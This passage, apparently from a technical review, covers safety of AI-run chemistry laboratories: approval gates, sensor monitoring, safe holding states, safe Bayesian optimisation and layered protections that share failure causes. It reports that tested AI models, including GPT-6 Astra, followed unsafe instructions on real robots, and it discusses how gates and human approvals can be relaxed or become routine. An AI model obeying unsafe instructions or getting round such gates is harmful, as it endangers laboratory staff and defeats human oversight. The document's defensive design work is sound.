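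Human approval is one layer in this scheme. Du and colleagues recommend a mode in which an operator confirms each action that changes an instrument's state or cannot be undone. They warn that an agent's memory of an earlier approval must not replace the authorisation record. For example, a planner's memory might show that a chemist approved "the usual 15 mL dose" on Monday. By Wednesday the reactor may hold a different mixture, so the system should check for a current approval of this dose in this vessel.

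Following their advice to give agents high-level tools could also make approval easier. An agent that needs an image should call one tool that takes the image, instead of moving motors, opening a shutter and reading a detector in separate calls. A person can understand "take an image here" more easily than forty motor positions. The tool's internal steps then need thorough testing, because the approver no longer sees them.

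### Gates in a flow-chemistry laboratory

In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent plan and supervise real chemistry for more than five days. The agent worked on RoboChem-Flex, a platform that pumps reagents through a small illuminated reactor. RoBridge, a service on the robot's own computer, sat between the agent and the platform and applied fixed rules to every request.

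RoBridge accepts only one active campaign, or series of experiments, at a time, so a second planner cannot start work on the same pumps. It also rejects requests that don't fit the robot's current state or the equipment now attached. The equipment check mattered in practice because the installed lamp had only five intensity levels, while the operator's settings and the platform's general description both allowed any intensity from 0 to 100 percent. The agent read the lamp's capabilities from RoBridge and planned around them.

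Before any chemistry can start, a technician must log in locally and certify that the vials are in the right places. A person is well suited to this check because someone at the bench can see the labels and the rack, which the planner cannot. On the invented bench, the technician could also certify the contents of the reagent bottle, the only condition in the written domain that no sensor checks. The certificate should lapse whenever someone refills or moves a bottle.

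The agent's own monitoring program raised an alert after any experiment with no detectable product and would have halted the campaign after five in a row, which would suggest a broken instrument. The campaign had only two zero-yield experiments, so the halt was never triggered. Results arrived about once an hour, so a real fault could have continued for about five hours. That delay may be acceptable for a poor measurement, but a leaking pump would need a much stricter rule, such as stopping at the first dose whose weight does not match the record.

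A person can easily relax a gate, as one exchange during the campaign shows. The platform rejected a measurement twice because a peak in the spectrum was too broad, at 0.28 and then 0.22 parts per million against a limit of 0.20. The agent advised against a third automatic attempt and suggested discarding the experiment or having someone inspect the spectra. The operator asked to try once more, the agent agreed, and the third measurement passed with a width of 0.11. The retry did no harm because this gate protected the quality of the data, but repeating a test until it passed would defeat the purpose of a gate that protected the reactor. A safety gate should therefore fix the number of permitted attempts so that neither the operator nor the agent can raise it during a run.

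### What an approver can judge

Another experiment by Möller and colleagues suggests that even a careful approver can miss serious problems. The agent was looking for a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets met a surface at an angle of 65°, and the operator explicitly approved each small step. The agent's program recorded every failed measurement as an angle of 180°, the worst possible result. This steered the search away from promising mixtures, and the agent found the mistake only when it reviewed the results. Two of the failures came from a backlight that had shifted slightly, which the experimentalist discovered by examining the equipment. The operator could not have detected either problem from the proposed mixtures.

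An approver on the bench would face similar limits. Suppose the planner proposes adding 75 mL of reagent in five equal doses.

| Question | Can the approver answer it from the plan? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does the solvent go in first? | Yes, from the order of the steps | Nothing more |
| Will the liquid stay below 200 mL? | Yes, if the plan gives the starting volume | A running total beside each dose |
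| Could the reactor overheat if cooling fails? | Not without the heat of reaction and the amount unreacted | The calculated worst-case temperature and its limit |
| Is coolant flowing? | No | A flow reading taken just before the dose |
| Is the right reagent in the bottle? | No | A check when someone fills the bottle, and a small trial dose |

The approval screen should therefore show the figures a person needs to decide and mark the steps that cannot be reversed. For this plan, "worst case 90 °C, limit 90 °C" is more useful than a page of pump commands because it shows that there is no room for error. The best reason to involve a chemist is that they may know something the plan doesn't mention, such as that this reaction stalls when the solvent is wet.

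Approval becomes routine when people are asked for it too often. AutoDNA's longest demonstration took 11,382 operations. A person who spent 20 seconds reviewing each one would need about 63 hours and would approve nearly all of them. *Safe-SDL* warns that too much information dulls operators' attention, and that oversight may become a formality as laboratories get faster and more complex. It cites no measurements from laboratories, but the risk is plausible, because someone who has approved 500 sound plans in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

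A laboratory can reduce this risk by asking people for approval less often. Software can approve repeats of tested recipes within the written domain, while a chemist reviews new reagents, larger quantities and irreversible steps. The laboratory could also occasionally add flawed plans to the queue, with the hardware disconnected, and record how often reviewers catch them. Without a measurement like this, it cannot know how much protection its approvals provide. No approval should be able to switch off the coolant function, because that function has to work even when the approver is wrong.

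### Standards and law

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. Both require engineers to identify the hazard, decide how much the protective function must reduce the risk, and show that the whole chain is reliable enough throughout its life. The required reliability is a "safety integrity level" from 1 to 4. For a function that rarely has to act, level 1 means it fails 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 of the times it is needed, and level 2 means 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the bench lost its coolant once a year and the function failed 1 time in 20, dosing would continue without cooling about once in 20 years.

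Under IEC 61511, the safety system should also be separate enough that a fault in the ordinary controls cannot disable it. A small research laboratory may have no legal duty to follow the standard, but applying this principle to a single reactor costs little.

The main standard for the arm is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, including functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. Part 2 covers the complete installation, with its gripper, load and surroundings. A laboratory that assembles its own bench takes on the responsibilities in Part 2, and a certificate for the bare arm doesn't cover an open vial of solvent in its gripper. The standard addresses industrial settings and harm to people, so it applies to a broken balance door mainly when the glass or spilled liquid could injure someone.

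The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is legally binding. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction to its text. Manufacturers must assess the risks, build control systems that fail safely and document how the machine meets the requirements. The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. A one-off bench might qualify, but a commercial robot that a laboratory buys for everyday work probably would not. Safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour need an outside assessment. This rule does not cover a barrier function with a fixed formula, but it might cover one that keeps relearning its limits from data.

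These texts neither list control barrier functions as a ready-made safety function nor rule them out. Benjumea and colleagues cite ISO 10218-1 alongside the 2016 paper on barrier functions in a list of existing approaches to robot safety, but that does not mean the standard accepts the method. The closest match in ISO 10218 is speed and separation monitoring, which keeps a robot far enough from people to allow for its speed, reaction time and stopping distance. The bench's barrier for the balance door is based on the same reasoning.

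A team that wanted credit for its barrier under these standards would have to justify the formula and also show an assessor how often the position sensors fail, whether the solver always finishes in time and what happens when it finds no solution. This would be hard for the general filter, which solves a quadratic program with many obstacles. The one-dimensional version is easier to defend because it only multiplies a distance by γ and caps the speed, and a certified safety controller could do both. For now, the practical course is to treat the full filter as part of the ordinary controls and to give the arm a separate, certified stop that works without it.

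## When the laboratory leaves its domain, and how to widen it

A certified stop protects the bench only against hazards that somebody foresaw. A part can still fail in a new way, a visitor can leave a bottle in the robot's path, and a planner searching for discoveries will eventually propose a reaction nobody has characterised. When a part fails or an object blocks the robot, the laboratory has to detect the problem and bring each process to a state in which it can wait. When the planner proposes an uncharacterised reaction, the team may want to extend the domain, and it needs a way to find the new limits without exceeding them.

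### Detecting a departure

The simplest monitor compares each sensor reading with the written limits several times a second. A lower warning threshold gives people time to act. On the invented bench, for example, the software could alert a chemist at 80 °C and stop dosing at 90 °C. The monitor can detect a fault that pushes a listed quantity out of range, but not a broken sensor that keeps reporting a normal value.

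Comparing sensors helps detect faults. If one probe in the reactor reads 60 °C and another reads 66 °C, the software can't determine which is right, so it should apply the limits to the higher reading and refuse new doses until somebody has checked both. Two probes of the same kind can still fail together, for instance if solid product coats them, so a measurement based on different physics is more useful. Coolant that flows through the jacket at 2 litres per minute and leaves 0.5 °C warmer than it entered is carrying away about 70 watts. If the contents still stay at 60 °C with the heater off, and the dosing record shows no unreacted reagent, something in the reactor is releasing heat that is not accounted for in the record.

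The monitor can also compare readings with the digital twin's predictions. When the two keep differing, *Safe-SDL* recommends running diagnostics and possibly restricting operations until someone resolves the discrepancy. Differences in either direction matter. If the twin predicts that a 5 mL dose will warm the contents by 4 °C and they warm by only 1 °C, the reactor breaches no threshold, but the missing heat suggests that reagent is accumulating, as it probably did before the explosion at the British dye factory.

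### Cameras and gas sensors

Readings from the reactor and the arm don't reveal a vial on the floor, so Veeramani and colleagues fitted a mobile robot with two cameras and two gas sensors. Their system, PREVENT, guided the robot through part of an X-ray diffraction workflow. While the robot drives, one camera covers the 70 cm of floor ahead, and a small neural network classifies each image as normal or hazardous. If the network detects a hazard, or if solvent vapour exceeds 2.5 parts per million, the robot stops and a larger model labels the hazard. If the label is harmless, the robot continues. Otherwise, it sends a picture to a chemist and waits for permission. Before handling a rack, the arm moves to a fixed viewpoint and makes one similar check.

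The researchers collected 5,003 images and trained the small network mainly on what a normal scene looks like, so that it would flag anything else. They first tested each part separately:

| Accuracy of each part alone | Driving | Picking up a rack | Placing a rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 96.7% | 96% | 92% |
| Larger model, before training on the laboratory's images | 63% | 40% | 48% |
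| Larger model, after training | 90.4% | 90.2% | 98% |
| Gas sensor | 88% | 90% | 90% |

The small network mostly missed small transparent objects and an uncapped vial in the farthest slot of a rack. The larger model mistook uneven patches of floor for objects and made errors when an obstruction and a spill appeared together, a combination missing from its training images. Gas readings from isopropanol often stayed below the threshold even when the liquid was exposed.

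The complete system made no errors in 30 runs with staged hazards and 30 without. The same robot without PREVENT failed in every run with a hazard, as expected, since it had no means of detecting one. Thirty hazard runs are a small sample, and a system that missed 1 hazard in 20 would still have about a 1 in 5 chance of a perfect result. The hazards were mostly of the kinds in the training images, so the trial provides little evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar ones.

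Another weakness is that the larger model examines only scenes an earlier check has flagged, so it can cancel a false alarm but cannot catch a hazard the earlier check missed. For example, a clear glass shard that gives off no vapour could pass unnoticed. The checks added about 8 percent to the time for driving, 15 percent for picking up a rack and 57 percent for placing one.

Fixed cameras can also watch over people. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for missing lab coats, people who may have collapsed, and unexpected heat. The researchers tested it on recordings from their laboratory with two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The better model correctly judged whether a worker was wearing a lab coat in 97.5 percent of cases, and recognised postures that might indicate an accident in 97 percent.

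These results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The 97 percent for accidents came from a series of three short questions. When the researchers listed several postures in one long question, the same model was right half the time and usually did not answer yes or no as instructed. The three questions took 6.7 seconds, which is fast enough to call for help but too slow to stop a robot arm in time.

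### Why an unfamiliar situation can look normal

Sensors measure only a few quantities, so very different situations can produce the same readings. Suppose the bench runs a new reaction whose by-product decomposes above 85 °C. At 60 °C, the temperature, weight, coolant flow and stirrer speed may all match those of the familiar reaction. Software trained on normal readings will detect nothing unusual, because no sensor measures the by-product. The first sign may be a sudden release of heat at 85 °C, which is still within the bench's temperature limit.

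Adding a different kind of measurement can reveal some of these cases. In *Safe-SDL*'s example, a mass spectrometer could not tell the by-product from the intended product, so the laboratory added nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass by their structure.

The software can check the planner's requests as well as the readings. If the planner requests a reagent that is not on the approved list, the experiment is outside the domain before anything moves, even if the bench looks normal. This check catches new conditions that the planner chooses, but not a mislabelled bottle or residue from an earlier experiment, so the bench still needs small quantities and passive protection.

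### Safe holding states

When the monitor raises an alarm, an arm can usually just brake, but a reaction may still need stirring and cooling. The team should therefore choose a safe holding state for each process before it starts, and record what that state depends on and how long it can last. These are invented examples for the bench:

| Process | Holding state | What it depends on | How long it can last |
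|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with an empty gripper | Brake and stay in place | Brakes that engage without power | Indefinitely |
| Arm carrying an open vial | Stop gently, then put the vial in a free rack slot if the path is clear | Power to the arm and gripper | Minutes in the gripper, because solvent evaporates; longer in the rack |
| Arm inside the balance | Stay there and keep the doors open | A block on the door command | Until someone has checked the way out |
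| Reactor with unreacted reagent | Shut the inlet valve; keep stirring and hold at 60 °C | Power, coolant and a working stirrer | Until the reagent has reacted, about 15 minutes |
| Reactor with no unreacted reagent | Cool to 25 °C | A mixture that is stable at that temperature | Hours or days, as the chemist specifies |
| Reactor without coolant | Shut the inlet valve and turn off the jacket heater; keep stirring | The limit on unreacted reagent, which keeps the worst case at 90 °C | Until the reagent has reacted and the contents have cooled |
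| Reactor with a stalled stirrer | Shut the inlet valve, keep the coolant on, leave the stirrer off | Coolant, and a person who can come soon | Uncertain |

Cooling the reactor to 25 °C immediately would leave the reagent unreacted. If half of the remaining reagent reacts every three minutes at 60 °C, 15 mL falls to about 0.5 mL in 15 minutes. The system can then cool the mixture. If the contents are already too hot, the jacket should cool them to 60 °C and hold them there.

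Several of these states need electricity. If the stirrer and coolant pump together draw 150 watts, a battery that stores 75 watt-hours can run them for half an hour, twice as long as the reagent needs. The controller beside the reactor should also store the correct holding state for the current stage, since the alarm may mean that the main computer or the network has failed.

A mobile robot needs a safe place to stop and a safe route to it. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues point out that a robot sent to a fixed parking area could drive through a fire. They asked the two models to choose positions on a map away from a simulated fire. Without a list of safe positions, the models succeeded in 1 to 6 of every 10 attempts. When the researchers removed every position too close to people or danger, the models succeeded in 8 to 10. For simulated accidents, one model succeeded in only 3 and 5 out of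 10 attempts, even with this shorter list.

Most of the improvement came from drawing safety perimeters on the map, which ordinary code can do. The same code could choose the nearest safe position and check the route to it. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that such models can't yet be trusted to make safety decisions alone, though they could alert a person who can make them.

### Repairing a fault from another room

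A holding state gives people time to act, but someone who walks in to deal with a spill may be exposed to it. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could repair faults by steering a robot arm remotely. Operators used a 3D mouse (a knob they could push, pull and twist) and watched video from a camera on the arm's wrist.

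In the first study, six people with little experience made 86 attempts to repair three staged faults: finishing an interrupted vial transfer, replacing a missing vial holder or picking up a dropped vial. The knob handled all six directions of movement and rotation in one control mode, while two of the rotations had separate keys in the other. The separate keys raised the success rate from 71 to 86 percent for the interrupted transfer, by 6 percentage points for the missing holder and by 22 for the dropped vial. Operators also took about 26 seconds less on average.

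The separate keys probably help because a slight twist of the wrist can jam a vial in a tight holder and trigger the arm's force protection. But each mode had only 14 or 15 attempts per fault, so the gains are just one to three extra successes.

In the second study, eight people each made 12 attempts to move the arm around obstacles and line up its camera with a marker. Fewer than half of the first two attempts succeeded, mostly because the arm overextended or reached a position from which it could not move freely. By the sixth attempt, everyone succeeded. The researchers then demonstrated two paths, one direct and one broken into simpler steps. The average time fell from 77 seconds to 43 with the direct path and 39 with the simpler steps. Practice may explain much of this improvement because the guided attempts always came later.

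A laboratory should train its operators in remote control before they need it, because a chemist who first tries it during a night-time fault may well fail. It should also keep the safety filter running while a person steers. Wu and colleagues gave their system a reset function that returned the arm to a neutral position, but the function could not avoid obstacles, so the operator had to watch for them.

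In a separate demonstration, an operator cleaned up a simulated chemical spill, sorted glassware and threw away sharp waste without entering the workspace. None of the tasks involved a reaction in progress. On the bench, the reactor would have to be in its holding state before the operator began, and the system would have to check the vials' positions before resuming automated work.

### Widening the domain on purpose

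A laboratory that only repeats approved experiments will discover little. *Safe-SDL* suggests adaptive domains, in which safety margins shrink where the laboratory has plenty of data and stay wide where it has little. The preprint lists this as future research and adds that someone must verify that a wider domain does not increase the actual risk.

Safe Bayesian optimisation is one way to widen a domain. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, software fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. It can learn where experiments fail only by letting some of them fail. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) defines the safe version as one in which every experiment, including those on the way to the best result, must satisfy the safety limits. This is easy when the team has a formula for the limit, because the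 software can check each candidate in advance, but harder when only an experiment can reveal where the limit is.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced a well-known method, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It starts from at least one condition that the team already knows to be safe. A Gaussian process then predicts the safety margin at other conditions, and its uncertainty grows with the distance from those already tested. The software certifies a condition x only if:

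μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0

Here μ is the predicted margin, σ is the standard deviation of the prediction, and β sets how cautious the method is. The left-hand side is the lower confidence bound. SafeOpt considers the certified conditions that might give the best result or whose test might enlarge the certified region. It tests the one with the most uncertain prediction, then updates the model. Later versions handle several safety limits at once, or finish enlarging the region before they search it for the best result.

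### An example with a hotter reaction

Suppose the bench's reaction gives off gas, and a scrubber on the vent can absorb up to 100 mL per minute. At 60 °C the gas flow peaks at 20 mL per minute, leaving a margin of 80 mL per minute. A chemist wants to know whether a hotter reaction would improve the yield. The software can apply the existing limit, T + 2r ≤ 90, which allows 10 mL of unreacted reagent at 70 °C and 6.5 mL at 77 °C. But nobody knows how much gas the reaction will produce at those temperatures.

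Before the first measurement, the model assumes a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 50 at every temperature. With β = 2, the lower bound is −100 everywhere, so the software treats all temperatures as unsafe until it has evidence. If the measurement at 60 °C is exact, the prediction for a temperature d degrees away is:

k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), μ = 80k, σ = 50√(1 − k²)

The correlation k is 1 at the tested temperature and falls towards 0 further away. The length scale ℓ, which the team sets to 15 °C, determines how quickly k falls.

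| Reactor temperature | Lower bound after the test at 60 °C | Lower bound after a second test at 70 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 65 °C | 43 | 66 |
| 70 °C | 4 | 60 (measured) |
| 75 °C | −31 | 23 |
| 77 °C | −43 | 6 |
| 80 °C | −58 | −18 |

After the first test, the software is allowed to try 70 °C but not 75 °C. At 70 °C the gas flow peaks at 40 mL per minute, which leaves a measured margin of 60 mL per minute and extends the certified region to 77 °C. If the model is right, a condition whose lower bound is exactly zero has about a 2 percent chance of being unsafe. A guarantee that covers a long series of tests needs a larger β.

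### Where the guarantee breaks

The calculation is only valid if the margin changes smoothly. In the formal theory, the margin must belong to a family of functions defined by the formula for k, and the team must know a bound on how sharply it can vary. A simpler version of the method assumes a maximum slope L for the margin m:

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|

If the margin can't fall by more than 8 mL per minute for each degree, a measured margin of 80 mL per minute means the next 10 degrees are safe. This limit on the slope is called a Lipschitz condition. A chemist can judge whether the limit is plausible more easily than whether ℓ should be 15. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* mentions researchers who used a method based on a Lipschitz condition to tune a car's steering control.

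A poor choice of settings can remove the protection without warning. If the team set ℓ to 30 °C instead of 15 °C, the single measurement at 60 °C would certify temperatures up to 81 °C. The same review describes 2019 work that reported safety violations caused by wrong model settings.

Even settings that fit all the data can fail when the chemistry changes suddenly. Between 60 and 70 °C, the gas flow doubled from 20 to 40 mL per minute. The same trend would give about 65 mL per minute at 77 °C, well within the scrubber's capacity. But if a by-product begins to decompose at 74 °C and adds another 120 mL per minute by 77 °C, the total at this certified temperature is 185 mL per minute, 85 more than the scrubber can handle. Further tests below 74 °C would only have narrowed the model's uncertainty around the wrong trend.

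The team can look for such changes before it starts. It could heat a few milligrams of the mixture in a calorimeter to well above the planned temperature and watch for a release of heat or gas. It could also run the first test at each new temperature with a tenth of the usual charge. In this example, the total gas flow at 77 °C, including gas from the decomposition, would be about 18.5 mL per minute, which the scrubber can absorb. A small test is less reliable for heat, because a small vessel loses heat faster relative to its contents, so a reaction that would run away in a larger vessel may go unnoticed. Some decompositions also take hours to speed up, so a short test can miss them.

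The optimiser should have no control over the scrubber's limit, the coolant function or the size of the dosing syringe. When it finds a wider region that appears safe, it can propose a new version of the domain for a chemist to approve. The proposal should list the tested conditions and the assumed smoothness, so the chemist can consider whether anything in the mixture might boil, crystallise or decompose within the new range.

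Researchers on self-driving laboratories have begun to show interest in these methods. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, cites SafeOpt and two of its successors. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites work that tuned a real isotope separator with safe Bayesian optimisation and used simulations to help model the safety limits. Simulations can reduce the number of cautious early tests, but their errors carry over into the model.

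Some proposals try to build safety into the model through physical laws. *Synergizing Physically Constrained MCMC and Chemical-Informed Gaussian Processes for Reaction Network Discovery* (2026) reports that its method reduced cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best possible result, by 74 percent in a benchmark based on styrene epoxidation. The paper also claims that its thermodynamic and conservation constraints keep the optimiser out of dangerous conditions. But many dangerous conditions are physically possible, so these constraints do not rule them out. A runaway reaction, for example, conserves energy just as a safe one does. The bench would still need its own limits on heat and gas.

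### Laboratories that change their own equipment

A planner may also need equipment that the laboratory doesn't have. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, gave an AI agent the task of filling such gaps. Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, the agent built a digital twin from photographs and product documents, wrote programs for the robots and tested the programs in simulation. It then refined the programs on the real equipment with the user's approval. When a stirring device had nothing to hold its vials, the agent designed a holder with three openings, printed it in plastic and used a robot arm to install it. The holder kept a vial in place during a 60-second stirring test.

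The system turns successful procedures into scripts that can run without the agent. Each script includes sensor checks and returns control to the agent when conditions no longer match those it was written for. This is a useful form of domain monitoring, but it puts a language model in charge just when the situation is unfamiliar. If a reaction is in progress, the script should bring the equipment to its holding state before asking the agent for a new plan.

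Bai and colleagues caution that checking a change in simulation covers only the shapes, device states and interactions that the twin models, so chemical hazards and delicate contact need further checks on the real equipment. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell success from failure. On one platform, the cameras could not show how far a needle could safely descend, and a human operator had to help establish the depth. The researchers also warn against relying on the AI model to refuse unsafe instructions, citing tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed such instructions. Their own system limits the robots' speed, stops them on unexpected contact and gives people a separate way to stop the work.

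A small change can introduce a new hazard. The printed holder was made of polylactic acid, a common printing plastic that softens at around 60 °C. That did not matter in the stirring test, but on the invented bench, a similar holder touching the 60 °C reactor could sag and tilt an open vial while the collision software still used the holder's original shape. The team would have to test the holder's resistance to heat and solvents as well as its fit.

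Other changes would invalidate figures in the bench's domain:

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier gripper | The arm can brake at 1 m/s² | Stopping distance at full speed with a full vial |
| Half as much solvent | Each millilitre of reagent adds at most 2 °C | Heat of reaction, stirring and cooling at the new volume |
| New dosing pump | No more than 1 mL drips in after a stop | Delivered weight, maximum rate and leakage after a stop |
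| Balance moved by 5 cm | The door is where the barrier function places it | Door position, switches and the arm's paths |

If the heavier gripper reduced the filter's usable braking from 1 to 0.6 m/s², the arm's γ would have to fall from 2 to 1.5 or less. With half the solvent, each millilitre of reagent could add about 4 °C, so at 60 °C the reactor could hold only 7.5 mL of unreacted reagent instead of 15 mL.

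The laboratory can record which parts, programs and measurements each limit depends on. When one of them changes, the software should withdraw approval from every operation that uses the limit until someone repeats the relevant tests. Bai and colleagues used a similar check for one program. They recorded a digital fingerprint of the reviewed file, and the software between the agent and the liquid handler rejected any altered version. A physical part has no such fingerprint, so the laboratory would have to weigh it, photograph it or have a person confirm that it is still the part the team tested.

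## What the combined guarantee covers and where it ends

Each test that the team repeats after changing its equipment protects an assumption behind one of the limits. For the invented bench, the limits and their assumptions combine into one long conditional sentence:

The combined guarantee is that the reactor's contents will not exceed 100 °C and a carried vial will stay at least 2 cm from the closed balance door. It holds if the reactor and the arm start inside their safe sets, the sensors and records are accurate to within their stated errors, and the pump, jacket and brakes perform as the team measured them. The bottle must also hold the reagent named on its label, that reagent must add at most 2 °C per millilitre, and nothing else in the reactor may release heat. Finally, the filter must find a safe command in time at every update, and nothing may act on the bench except through the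 checks.

The combined guarantee covers one temperature and one distance. It does not cover toxic fumes or the identity of the product, so the bench could still injure somebody while the guarantee holds.

Ordinary engineering can secure some of the conditions. Software can check the starting state before each job, and margins of known size can absorb sampling delays, actuator faults and position errors. No layer can secure the others. The filter cannot check that the bottle holds the right reagent, because its formula relies on the label being correct. A simulation cannot predict heat from a reaction that its equations leave out, and no software can stop a person from pouring something into the reactor.

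### Layers that share a mistake

*Safe-SDL* makes the stronger claim that no single fault can cause physical harm without getting through "multiple independent protection layers". If the language model invents an unsafe procedure, the orchestration layer should reject it. If a bug in that layer produces an unsafe command, the barrier function in the execution layer should block it.

This argument works well for faults that begin in the planner, since neither the domain check nor the barrier relies on the planner's reasoning. It is weaker for faults in the information that the layers share. In the *Safe-SDL* protocol, the Test phase checks the simulated course against the same written limits and safety function that the filter uses later. The preprint's example of a safety function for a reactor is the maximum temperature minus the current temperature, which does not account for unreacted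 reagent.

Suppose the bench used that function and its domain limited only the current temperature. The planner then requested 30 mL of reagent at 60 °C. The domain check would pass, because 60 °C is below the 90 °C limit. The digital twin, simulating continued coolant flow, might predict a peak of 75 °C, so the simulation test would pass too. The filter would calculate a margin of 40 °C and let the pump run. If the cooling failed just after the dose, the contents could reach 120 °C. All three checks would have approved the dose because of the same missing term.

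Layers can also share a sensor. If all three take the temperature from a probe that reads 12 °C low, a reactor at 72 °C appears to be at 60 °C. With 15 mL of unreacted reagent, it could then reach 102 °C, although the calculated worst case is 90 °C. A wrong label has a similar effect. If the bottle holds a liquid that releases twice as much heat as the named reagent, the name on the label still passes the domain check, the twin simulates the named reagent, and the filter calculates with 2 °C per millilitre. A 15 mL dose could take the reactor from 60 to 120 °C.

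Even a small amount of sharing matters a great deal. Suppose each of three layers misses 1 percent of dangerous faults. If the misses are independent, all three layers miss 0.01³ of the faults, or one in a million. Now suppose 10 percent of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three layers at once. The fraction of faults that gets through is:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

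The shared causes let one in a thousand faults through all the layers, and coincidences between separate failures add fewer than one in a million. The layers therefore let through about a thousand times as many faults as they would if their failures were independent.

| Number of layers, each missing 1% of faults | Share of misses with a common cause | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | 1 in 100 |
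| 3 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness barely helps, while removing nine-tenths of the shared causes of failure means about a tenth as many dangerous commands get through. If 1 percent of the commands were dangerous in a run as long as AutoDNA's, which had 11,382 operations, there would be about 114 of them. One would get through about every nine runs with the shared causes, compared with roughly every 8,800 runs if the layers failed independently.

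These rates are invented, and *Safe-SDL* reports no measured rates. An average miss rate also hides the worst cases. When the bottle is mislabelled, every layer that relies on the label misses the fault, so three such layers protect no better than one.

### Using different sensors and models

A designer can reply that the layers should use different evidence, as *Safe-SDL* recommends for sensors. For example, the pump measures volume and the scales measure weight, so together they give the liquid's density. If a 5 mL dose weighs 6 g instead of 5 g, either the pump has delivered too much or the liquid is the wrong one. The heat from a small trial dose adds another kind of evidence.

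*Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the University of Liverpool in which mobile robots carried samples from a synthesis machine to a mass spectrometer, which measures the masses of molecules, and to a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument, which gives information about their structure. In one experiment, the system tried 18 combinations of ingredients that might assemble into larger, cage-like molecules. It compared the measured masses with 1,110 calculated values and looked for NMR spectra simple enough to suggest a symmetrical structure. Each test alone accepted some mixtures that it should have rejected. Only two combinations passed both tests, and the system repeated each six times to check that the result was reproducible.

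Another mixture passed the NMR test but failed the mass test, and the chemists still have not determined its structure. Disagreement between instruments is a good reason to stop, but it may not be enough to identify the mixture.

Requiring two independent instruments to agree makes a missed fault less likely, but it also rejects more good batches, because a false alarm from either instrument is enough to reject one. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of good batches, the pair rejects almost 10 percent. Many laboratories may also lack a suitable second instrument. *Autonomous platforms for data-driven organic synthesis* (2022) noted that most platforms had only liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, although working out a molecule's structure may require NMR.

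Making models independent is harder than it looks. The bench's worst-case formula and a simulation based on reaction rates use different equations, but both need the heat of reaction. If the figure of 2 °C per millilitre came from one faulty calorimeter run, both will be wrong. The team could measure the heat again on another instrument for the second model, but two groups of competent chemists might still overlook the same side reaction.

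### A hazard outside the state

A barrier function can work as intended and still not prevent damage from something it leaves out. In *Automation isn't automatic*, Christensen, Yunker and colleagues (2021) describe a student building a chemistry robot in which one of the valves reacts with a starting material. The story is invented, but they say it is familiar. They have also had trouble themselves with strongly acidic liquids in the stainless steel needles that most chemistry robots use.

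Suppose a new reaction forms a little acid as an unexpected by-product, and the acid slowly corrodes the reagent inlet valve. For weeks, the temperature, volume, coolant flow and unreacted reagent all stay within their limits. Then the coolant fails when the worst-case temperature is already 90 °C. The valve closes but no longer seals, and half a millilitre of reagent leaks through every minute. After 12 minutes, the extra 6 mL has raised the worst-case temperature to 102 °C.

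The domain would not have prevented this. An example rule in *Safe-SDL* requires any two materials in contact to be compatible, but the software can apply it only to materials in its records. Nobody had entered the by-product, and probably nobody had entered the metal in the valve.

Christensen and colleagues describe an automated reaction at Bristol Myers Squibb in which an unlisted quantity, humidity, made the results unreliable. One ingredient absorbed water from the air while chemists weighed it, and the results had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 60 percent. Weighing the ingredient in a glovebox reduced this to 19 percent. The same omission could be dangerous with a water-sensitive substance such as a Grignard reagent.

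A good hazard analysis reduces such omissions, but no calculation can show that none remain. This is another reason to keep quantities small when the chemistry is new.

### A wrong state that passes every check

Sometimes the state includes the right quantity but has the wrong value for it, with no indication of uncertainty. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of the synthesis whose by-product had the same mass as the intended product. It cites Christensen and colleagues and *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* for this case, both perspective articles rather than reports of a single experiment. Dai and colleagues at Liverpool describe a closely matching case, but *Safe-SDL* does not cite their paper, so the connection is an inference.

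The Liverpool system made five compounds of a kind useful in drug research, repeated each synthesis on a larger scale, and then used the compounds in two types of further reaction. In one of these further reactions, one part of the molecule bonded to another and formed a ring. The resulting molecule was an isomer of the intended product, meaning that it had the same atoms in a different arrangement. The two therefore had the same mass, and neither chromatography nor mass spectrometry could distinguish them.

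In the earlier stages, the system accepted a reaction only if it passed both the mass and NMR tests. For the last stage, the chemists programmed it to use only chromatography and mass spectrometry, because the NMR signals of the larger molecules and the solvents overlapped too much on their small instrument. The system still recorded the NMR spectra, and people noticed the problem when they inspected them. X-ray measurements on a crystal confirmed the ring.

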